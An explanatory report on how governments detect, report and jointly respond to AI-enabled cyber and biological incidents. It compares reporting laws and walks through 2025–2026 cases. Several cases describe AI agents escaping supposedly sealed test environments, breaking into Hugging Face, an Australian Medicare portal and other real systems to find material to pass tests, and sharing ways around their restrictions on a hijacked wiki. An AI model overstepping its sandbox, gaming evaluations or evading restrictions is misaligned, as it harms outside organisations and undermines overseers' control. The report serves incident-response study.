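# International Arrangements for Responding to AI-Enabled Cyber and Biological Incidents

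## AI-enabled incidents and the tasks of an international response

An AI-enabled incident is a harmful or dangerous event in which an AI system gave material help to a person or acted outside its authorised scope. A criminal might use a language model to break into a bank or to learn how to grow a pathogen. An AI system might also break into a bank by itself while doing a task that nobody meant to involve the bank.

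AI-enabled incidents cross borders easily. An AI model's developer (the company or body that trains it and usually controls access to it), the computers that run it, the attacker and the victims can all be in different countries. When they are, no single government has both the information and the legal powers to deal with the whole incident. Governments have long experience of responding together to epidemics and nuclear accidents, less with cyberattacks, and hardly any with incidents involving AI.

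Official definitions disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves the term "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it* for events that led to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. It calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD uses "AI disaster" for an event that disrupts a society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources, which is roughly the point at which it needs foreign help.

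The American cybersecurity guidance *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader legal definition of an incident, which includes an imminent threat to a computer system as well as actual damage. The broader definition suits an international response better, because a government that waits for casualties loses the time in which other governments could have helped. This is why the definition above includes the phrase "harmful or dangerous". By contrast, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm before a duty to report begins.

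### Three kinds of incident

**A person misuses a model.** The attacker chooses the goal and uses an AI system to pursue it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which human operators chose the targets and the model did most of the work of breaking in. In biology, Chan's concern in *AI risks from non-state actors* is that models could help an unskilled person obtain materials and follow laboratory procedures.

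**An AI agent exceeds its scope.** An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can do damage that its operator never asked for, as the 2026 agent incidents showed. There may be no criminal to arrest. The organisation that ran the agent probably holds the best evidence but may also have the most to lose by disclosing it.

**AI involvement is suspected but unproven.** This category describes what investigators know so far, and the cause may turn out to be misuse, a stray agent or no AI at all. Many incidents will probably start in this category. Gomez and colleagues' framework for escalating incidents first tests whether AI was a causal factor and attaches confidence levels to the answer. Using confidence levels seems right because officials have to treat patients and disconnect machines long before anyone can give a firm yes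 or no.

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) uses a common division of AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Structural risks are unintended effects on society at large. They may be serious, but they involve no particular event for emergency responders to address.

### What a response consists of

A response involves six tasks, roughly in this order:

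1. **Detect.** Someone notices that something is wrong. It may be a hospital laboratory, a developer's monitoring staff or a CSIRT (a computer security incident response team, the technical unit that handles cyber incidents for a country or organisation).
2. **Notify.** One government or company formally warns another.
3. **Assess.** Officials work out what has happened, how far it has spread and whether AI played a part. They also decide whether the incident has passed the escalation threshold, the test for moving it from national to international handling. In health, the best-known decision of this sort is the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) by the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO).
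4. **Contain.** Responders stop the spread. They isolate patients, disconnect networks, close the attacker's account or cut off the computing power behind an agent.
5. **Treat or repair.** Doctors treat the sick, and engineers restore systems and data.
6. **Investigate.** Investigators establish the cause and, where they can, make an attribution: a finding that a particular person, group, company or state was responsible.

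Both fields already use shorter versions of this list. Nelson and colleagues organise the handling of a cyber incident under "detect", "respond" and "recover". In public health, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* sets out the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions, such as an initial investigation, within another seven days.

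In practice, responders don't carry out these tasks in order. During its ten-day investigation in 2025, Anthropic banned accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities while it was still mapping the campaign. Investigation comes last on the list, but the evidence for it has to be preserved from the first hour. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes intruders who stayed hidden in networks for nearly 400 days. The victims' standard practice was to keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruders got in was gone by the time anyone looked.

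### One attack, four jurisdictions

A hypothetical case shows why the tasks of an international response are hard to divide among countries. A man in Argentina rents access to an AI agent, trained by a Canadian company and running in a data centre in Finland, and uses it to lock the patient records of several hospitals in Kenya.

Kenya is the affected state, meaning the state whose people, systems or territory the incident harms. Its hospitals detect the attack and its officials can take them offline, but those officials have no authority over the account used in the attack. The company can close that account and preserve the logs, and Canada is the country best placed to make it do so. Finland can reach the servers, and a compute cut-off is easier where the compute is located, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). Argentina can arrest the man. Kenya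 has the most urgent need to act, but it depends on these three countries for nearly everything except disconnecting its own systems, and at the start it may not know which countries it needs.

An open-weight model would make an incident like this harder to stop. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot withdraw. If the man had run one on his own computer, there would have been no account for the company to close and no server in Finland to switch off.

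### How cyber and biological incidents differ

Cyber incidents are usually said to unfold at machine speed, and biological ones over incubation periods (the time between infection and the first symptoms). This contrast describes attacks well. WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a single day in May 2017, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. Anthropic reports that at the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Attacks have also become faster without AI. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group gaining access to a network and a second group taking it over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which he attributes to closer cooperation among criminals.

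Kutscher's median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and for espionage the median was 122 days. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed 41 public health events in five countries between 2018 and 2022 and found a median of 6 days from emergence to detection, though the slowest took 157. An earlier set of 296 outbreaks, cited in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, had a median of 8 days. These samples aren't strictly comparable, since Mandiant counts the break-ins it investigated and the health study covers events its reviewers selected, but they are enough to show that cyber incidents are not always detected sooner than outbreaks. Machine speed mainly shortens the time between noticing an attack and having to act on it.

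How much AI adds to this is less settled. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) expected AI to make cyberattacks faster and more frequent and to let more people carry them out, but to leave the nature of cyber risk much the same in the short term. Their forecast covers people who use AI as a weapon, but not an AI agent that breaks into a system without being instructed to.

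Cyber and biological incidents differ more in their remedies than in their timing. An independent researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry on the evening of the attack by buying a domain name. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy to every machine that needs it, but it doesn't always exist in time. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, a week before the patch came out. Restoring what an attack has already broken is slower and often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues.

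Responding to an outbreak requires developing, manufacturing and delivering medical countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs and tests. During COVID-19, governments used measures ranging from voluntary distancing to mandatory quarantine, but Chatham House credits vaccines and their high uptake with the sharp fall in the global fatality rate. Vaccines are also scarce at first, and governments competed for them, which they do not have to do for software patches.

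The hardest difference to address is that AI involvement is harder to detect in a biological incident than in a cyberattack. An attacker may use a model during a cyberattack, and the model's developer can sometimes see this as it happens, which is how Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign. With a biological weapon, the model's help comes earlier, perhaps by months, in a conversation about methods. A laboratory can sequence the pathogen and may find signs of engineering, but neither the outbreak nor the genome shows whether the person who made the pathogen had help from a chatbot.

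Gomez and colleagues describe the same gap from the developer's perspective. The company may see its model give weapons assistance but never learn whether anyone was harmed, because the harm happens outside its systems. The health ministry sees the patients but has no reason to contact an AI company. Someone has to connect the developer's records with the ministry's, and if the model was open-weight and ran on a private machine, the developer has no record of the use. Many biological cases may therefore remain "suspected but unproven".

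### Three forms of arrangement

Governments can organise a joint response in three broad ways.

A **coalition of the willing** is a group of states that choose to act together without needing the consent of a universal body. Its members can prepare in advance rather than improvise. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders rehearsed their response to a simulated earthquake together and developed a joint operating procedure for it. The paper argues that AI laboratories, cloud providers and governments need a similar procedure.

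A **UN-mandated body** is a mission, mechanism or forum that the Security Council, General Assembly or Secretary-General creates or authorises for a specific purpose. Its authority comes from its mandate. If no suitable mandate exists when an incident begins, diplomats have to agree on one while it is under way.

A **standing authority** is a permanent organisation with staff, procedures and powers that its members agreed before any incident. The European Union is one for its own member states. The WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are the main global examples. Both belong to the UN family, but they count here as standing authorities because their powers exist before an incident. The International Health Regulations already oblige states to report outbreaks to the WHO within set times, so nobody has to pass a resolution first. The IAEA maintains a standard classification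 of nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to negotiate definitions during a crisis. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) treats both organisations as models of coordination that states commit to beforehand.

Powers granted in advance can still be weak. Chatham House observes that the WHO had no means of enforcement during COVID-19, and national governments largely acted on their own. The forms can also overlap. Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents and activate them without waiting for states to agree, which would give the office some of the readiness of a standing authority.

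### Four criteria

Four criteria make it possible to judge how any of these arrangements performed in practice, provided that each criterion comes with something an outsider can check.

| Criterion | Meaning | What to check in a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The time from detection to notification, to a decision, and to the first joint action | The date and hour of each step |
| Command clarity | Whether everyone knows who decides, who carries out the decision and who can overrule it | A written plan that names the lead; conflicting orders, or responders left waiting for advice |
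| Legitimacy | Whether a response has a legal basis and the states it affects accept it | The treaty article, resolution or consent behind it; whether affected states joined in or protested |
| Accountability | Whether those who respond must explain themselves to someone who can impose a consequence or a remedy | A body with power to demand answers; any penalty, correction or compensation that followed |

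Speed is the easiest to measure, and public health has an agreed standard for it, the 7-1-7 target. The WHO's current programme of work includes this target, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Of the 41 events in the five-country study, 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification, which takes only a message, and 49% for early response. The definition in the table measures speed from detection, so an arrangement that detects incidents late can still score well. Records should therefore include the date of emergence when it can be established.

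When it is unclear who is in command, organisations may act without instructions. During the WannaCry attack, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because "they had not received central advice early enough", according to a source quoted by Chatham House. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that governments choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that someone must have clear authority to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application that customers depend on. Clear authority is harder to establish across borders, because the state that gives the order and the company that must obey it may not share a legal system.

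Legitimacy and speed can reinforce each other or conflict. Chatham House argues that an authority can decide quickly when people recognise it as legitimate, and that the response fragments or stalls when they contest it. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, however, the two conflicted. Central banks and finance ministries moved fast because emergency powers let them bypass the usual vetoes, and many poorer countries then had to accept rules they had little part in writing. Rice and Lindsey Curtet make the opposite complaint, that global governance is too costly and slow for problems that need an immediate answer.

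Accountability requires more than scrutiny. After COVID-19, the Lancet Commission, an expert panel convened by a medical journal, published a severely critical report that found failures of prevention, transparency and cooperation around the world. But the commission could not compel governments to answer its questions or order anyone to correct the failures.

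## Incidents so far and how late other governments heard of them

Dates published by companies and governments show how late the warnings came in several AI-enabled incidents. The delay has two parts. The time to detect runs from the event until someone who can explain it notices it, and the time to tell runs from then until the victim or its government hears of it. A law that requires prompt reporting shortens only the time to tell, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

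Authorities heard fairly quickly about the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September, warned victims and authorities within about ten days, and published its findings on 13 November. The attackers, whom Anthropic judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had targeted about thirty organisations through accounts on Anthropic's own service, which the company was already monitoring for misuse. Anthropic did not say which countries' authorities it contacted, so some governments may have learned of the campaign from news reports.

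The agent incidents of 2026 went worse. In most of them, the developer was running a test or training exercise and was not watching for an attack on anyone else.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

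Hugging Face detected the attack first and, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware, ended it two days later. On 16 July it disclosed the attack and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Tom's Hardware put the delay at ten days, which fits the date of the public statement better than that of the private warning.

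Eight days understates OpenAI's delay, because its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. According to OpenAI, an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and they shut that service down. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

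OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people who saw them did not understand them, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. A duty to notify would have done little good in June because nobody at the company thought there was anything to report.

Both companies are American, so the case did not test whether one government would warn another. Hugging Face knew for at least four days that an AI agent had attacked it without knowing whose agent it was. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other, in a similar case, that no deliberate attack was under way.

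### Breaches that came to light later

The July break-in prompted developers to search their records. OpenAI (2026) described one incident in its first public statement. An update on 28 July added "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's publicly exposed credentials, including those for four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident. By 6 October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search.

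Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The public learned of the earliest activity three to four months after it happened.

Google's case is the least documented. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item from bzh.life, mentions in passing that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The breaches had become public by late September, about four months later. The item calls this the first known case of an AI system leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's breaches going back to April. It does not name the companies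 or their countries, or identify who noticed the breaches.

In another case, which began in May, OpenAI agents with read-only internet access found a way to write to a dormant German-language programming wiki. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. *The Crowd in the Machine* reports about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-chosen names. A moderator started deleting the pages but may have taken them for spam. An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, later reconstructed what had happened.

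### The Medicare portal

Australia's case is the best documented, because a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* builds a timeline from them.

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June 2026 (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files from the portal. It had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

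OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles said the agent's contact with three other health and crime-statistics sites looked entirely normal. By the October hearing, the number of federal and state websites known to be involved had grown to at least five, and the agent had obtained non-public data from some of them.

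The breach took 54 days to detect. The portal had refused the agent several times before it got in, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, but nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

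OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government about the breach, writing to Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, about a week before the government received formal notice. If that is right, OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to tell a senior minister about the breach and did not take it.

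The total is 83 days. The figure of 84 comes from combining the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI had sent the warning to an Australian government inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until a routine daily check on Friday afternoon. Staff began testing whether the flaw was real after the weekend and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

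The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident partly because a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it. Garrett McDonald, chief information security officer at Services Australia, replied that nobody had, because his team had been concentrating on verifying the flaw and limiting the damage. That was reasonable for an ordinary software flaw. Services Australia had rated the incident's impact "low", which was accurate by the usual measure, the damage done. But the rating could not show that this was the first time in Australia that an AI agent had broken into a government system of its own accord.

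The harm was small, but the flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent first used it, and OpenAI had a record of it for 34 of those days. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too. HeadTopics reports that Australia's Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, has said the gap between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. His figure may well be rough, but even if the gap were much longer, an attacker would have had time to get in before OpenAI wrote.

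Australia's government had its own reasons for keeping quiet. On 18 September a minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish before they were ready, and McDonald planned to ask the company to say nothing publicly unless both sides agreed. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email. The delay gave investigators time to check the logs, but any other country running a similar portal had to wait until the announcement to learn of the breach, unless somebody had warned it privately.

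### The hearing and the official review

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman had declined to attend, and opened with an apology. Kwon's main admission was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. It promised to notify affected parties at once, keep them updated, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting.

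Kwon pointed to a better result from the week before, when OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when models misuse the internet during tests. This is a single case, described by a company that wanted to show improvement, but the explanation is plausible because live monitoring can shorten the time to detect a hack, which made up most of the Medicare delay.

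Anthropic testified on the same day. It had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

On 10 November the government announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, including mandatory reporting of AI-caused breaches within a fixed time and clearer rules for how agencies escalate cyber incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties". The full review had not been published at the time of the announcement, so outsiders could not check how the reviewers reached their findings.

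OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government had not done so, even though it was the victim and knew who was responsible. By contrast, Hugging Face, a private company, had reported its break-in to law enforcement within days, before it knew who had done it.

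The ASD issued a broader warning on 27 October, calling AI an "unprecedented" threat and saying that hackers and state-backed groups were using it to find weaknesses faster, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The agency had sent out more than 4,400 warnings in the previous year, up 80%. Those warnings covered cyber threats in general, so the total is a poor guide to how many incidents involved AI.

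### The delays side by side

A dash in the table marks a step that the accounts above do not establish. Where the developer and the victim noticed an incident at different times, the time to detect is based on when the developer noticed it.

| Case | When it happened | Time to detect | Time to tell the victim | When it became public | First to notice | Government told before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
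| Espionage campaign using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | — | Within about 10 days | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic | Authorities that Anthropic did not name |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April 2026 | — | — | 30 July 2026 | — | — |
| Google's test breaches | May 2026 | — | — | By late September 2026 | — | — |
| German-language wiki | From May 2026 | — | — | During 2026 | Apparently a wiki moderator | — |
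| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 54 days | 29 days | 24 September 2026 | OpenAI | Australia |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 8 days | 1 day | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Law enforcement, told by Hugging Face |
| New South Wales | About the end of September 2026 | — | Within 48 hours | By 6 October 2026 | OpenAI | New South Wales |

OpenAI came close to the pace of the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks in the Hugging Face incident but missed it by a wide margin in the Medicare incident. Much of the difference probably came from whether the victim had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face had caught the intruder and said so publicly, which gave OpenAI a reason to check its own systems. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so OpenAI had no outside prompt or pressure.

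The cases with known dates may not be typical. No public timeline exists for most of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI contacted, and some of them may have waited longer than Australia did. The Medicare case may also have attracted attention because it went unusually badly.

None of these accounts mentions an international body detecting an incident, passing on a warning or helping. Governments that heard directly about a developer's agent heard from the developer. Australia's warning came from a company in San Francisco, and the published timeline shows no role for the United States government in delivering it.

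The closest thing to an intergovernmental response came afterwards, in late September, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which is roughly what happened to Medicare. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report to them. In mid-November, shortly before the two presidents were due to meet again, outside analysts were still asking whether the text defined an "incident".

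### Biology

There is no confirmed biological attack on the public record in which an AI model gave material help. This is less reassuring than it would be for cyberattacks, because AI involvement is much harder to detect in biological attacks. The available evidence comes from experiments and rehearsals.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in 2026, is the most direct experiment. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given a series of practical tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025. The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI did, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

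The two groups were nearly equal in size, and those percentages represent four people in one and five in the other. With so few people finishing, this endpoint could have detected only a very large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the other group. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

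The trial is decent evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step, and it can't establish what newer models would do.

Tabletop exercises explore what governments would do once people fell ill. Officials receive news of an imaginary crisis in stages and debate how to respond. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, ran a well-known one with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. In the scenario, an unusual strain of monkeypox spread around the world over 18 months and killed 270 million people. The 19 senior participants, who came from several continents, learned only late in the exercise that terrorists had released an engineered virus.

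The organisers concluded that the world needed earlier and clearer warnings, and plans that would trigger national measures before anyone was certain what was happening. They also recommended a new UN mechanism for investigating outbreaks of unknown origin. The scenario tested the public health response but did not include an AI model. Participants therefore never had to find out whether a company in another country had a record of the attacker asking its model for help, or persuade that company to look, as an AI-enabled outbreak would require.

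## How governments warn each other

Most warnings in the 2025 and 2026 cases went straight from a company to the victims, and governments joined in late or not at all. In an orderly warning, the developer would tell its own government, that government would tell others at risk, and technical teams would exchange the details engineers need to find and fix the vulnerability.

Some steps in this reporting process have firm deadlines. AI developers must report serious incidents in the European Union and California, and governments must warn one another about dangerous disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. But no treaty requires a government to warn another country because AI was involved. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's systems, the US government has no specific duty to share what it knows.

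### From the developer to its own government

The EU has the most detailed timetable. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into days:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
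- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns of, or reasonably suspects, a causal link between its model and the incident. Including suspicion matters because AI involvement in many incidents is suspected but unproven. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still comply with the Act in some other way, or the Commission can fine it.

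California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a normal deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

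These fines are small for the companies. California's maximum fine is about what OpenAI was spending every two days on its search for past misbehaviour by its agents. The laws probably influence companies more through embarrassment and the attention of regulators than through the fines.

China's rules set much shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours and most other network operators have four. Officials who receive reports of the most serious infrastructure incidents have 30 minutes to pass them to higher authorities. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause reports what it knows and adds the rest later. If late reporting or concealment leads to serious harm, the operator and the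 managers responsible face heavier punishment.

The Chinese deadlines are hard to compare with the American ones because China's measures bind whoever runs the affected network, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind the company that built the model. This difference would have decided the outcome in the Medicare case. The agency running the portal had noticed nothing, so a one-hour deadline for the agency would have produced no report. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim noticed first and the developer took days to notice. A country that wants reports of both kinds of incident needs to require both parties to report.

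How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that copies some non-public statistics from a health portal does not clearly fit any of these categories. OpenAI could therefore have waited its 29 days without missing California's deadline.

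OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the victim had been a European agency and the AI Office had treated the intrusion as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it under the EU code by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, and someone there would still have needed to tell the agency.

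### From one government to the others

The clearest duty to warn other countries is in public health. The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, require a state to assess events using a decision test set out in an annex, and to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing one as a possible international emergency. The WHO then passes the information to other states. Each state also names a national focal point, an office the WHO can reach at any hour.

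The 24 hours start when the assessment ends, so a slow assessment delays the warning without breaking the deadline. The regulations limit this delay by setting a 48-hour target for national officials to assess urgent reports. However, a report worth assessing can take far longer to reach those officials.

A state that doesn't report an outbreak faces no fine, but the WHO and other countries may still learn of it. WHO staff can collect reports from journalists, doctors or other governments and ask the state to verify them, and the state must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses the WHO's help and the danger is serious enough, the WHO may share what it has with other countries. Governments must also tell the WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a risk abroad that could spread internationally, such as an infected traveller.

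These rules would cover an outbreak that somebody started with a chatbot's help, because states must share information about an unusual event whatever its origin. But the information would describe patients and a pathogen. Nobody has the corresponding power to ask an AI developer's government whether the company holds relevant records and to get a reply the next day.

For cyberattacks, the EU comes closest to requiring governments to warn each other. Its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers hospitals, banks, power companies and many public bodies. They must send their national authority or computer security incident response team (CSIRT) an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. A national regulator can fine an organisation that fails to report. When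 an incident affects two or more member states, the national authorities that receive the report must inform the other affected states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "without undue delay", but they have no deadline in hours.

California's emergency office may forward a developer's report to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. The law also doesn't require either government to alert a foreign victim. A developer could report to California fully and on time while a ministry in Canberra or Nairobi kept running the vulnerable system.

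| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | If they stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | A state tells the WHO | 24 hours after assessment | No fine; the WHO can use other sources and ask for a reply within 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | A developer tells the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | The Commission can fine it for breaching the AI Act |
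| EU's NIS2 directive | An operator of important services tells its CSIRT or national authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | National fines |
| California's SB 53 | A developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A developer tells the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
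| China's reporting measures | A network operator tells the Chinese authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | Penalties under cybersecurity law, heavier if the delay does serious harm |

Governments that want to share incident reports may find them hard to compare, because one office may file an event under the sector it affected and another under the type of model. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items that a report on an AI incident can contain, such as what happened, when, how severe the harm was and which system was involved. Using the framework is voluntary, but seven of the items are mandatory in reports that do. It sets no deadline for reporting. The framework would be most useful for spotting patterns across countries, such as AI agents from one developer probing health portals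 in several of them. It would be less useful in the first hours of an emergency, when officials need a phone number and a few basic facts more than a complete form.

### From one technical team to another

Engineers often contact their counterparts abroad without waiting for their governments. A CSIRT that finds an attacker's server in another country can write to the team there and ask it to get the server taken down. The message usually contains details a machine can search for, such as internet addresses, fingerprints of malicious files or the name of the flaw the attacker used. For a runaway agent, the useful details would also include the developer's account identifiers and the times of the agent's requests, so that the victim could find those requests in its logs.

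The EU's CSIRTs Network brings together national incident response teams and the team that protects the EU's own institutions. ENISA provides its secretariat. Members exchange information about incidents and can help one another respond. The network was new when WannaCry struck in May 2017, and ENISA described the joint work on that attack as the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level.

The main worldwide meeting place for incident response teams is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association. It was founded in 1990, after early internet worms had shown that teams working on the same attack often didn't know of one another. FIRST now has hundreds of member teams from governments, companies and universities in more than 100 countries. Existing members have to sponsor each newcomer, which gives teams some reason to believe messages from other members.

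FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share a message. Red limits it to the people addressed, while clear allows sharing with anyone. Similar simple labels would be useful for AI incidents, because a developer may be willing to warn another country's engineers about a flaw long before it is willing to make the flaw public.

Members of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) have no duty to answer each other's messages, and they can be cut off for political reasons. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Engineers in those countries lost a way to exchange warnings at a time when the risk of misreading a cyberattack had risen.

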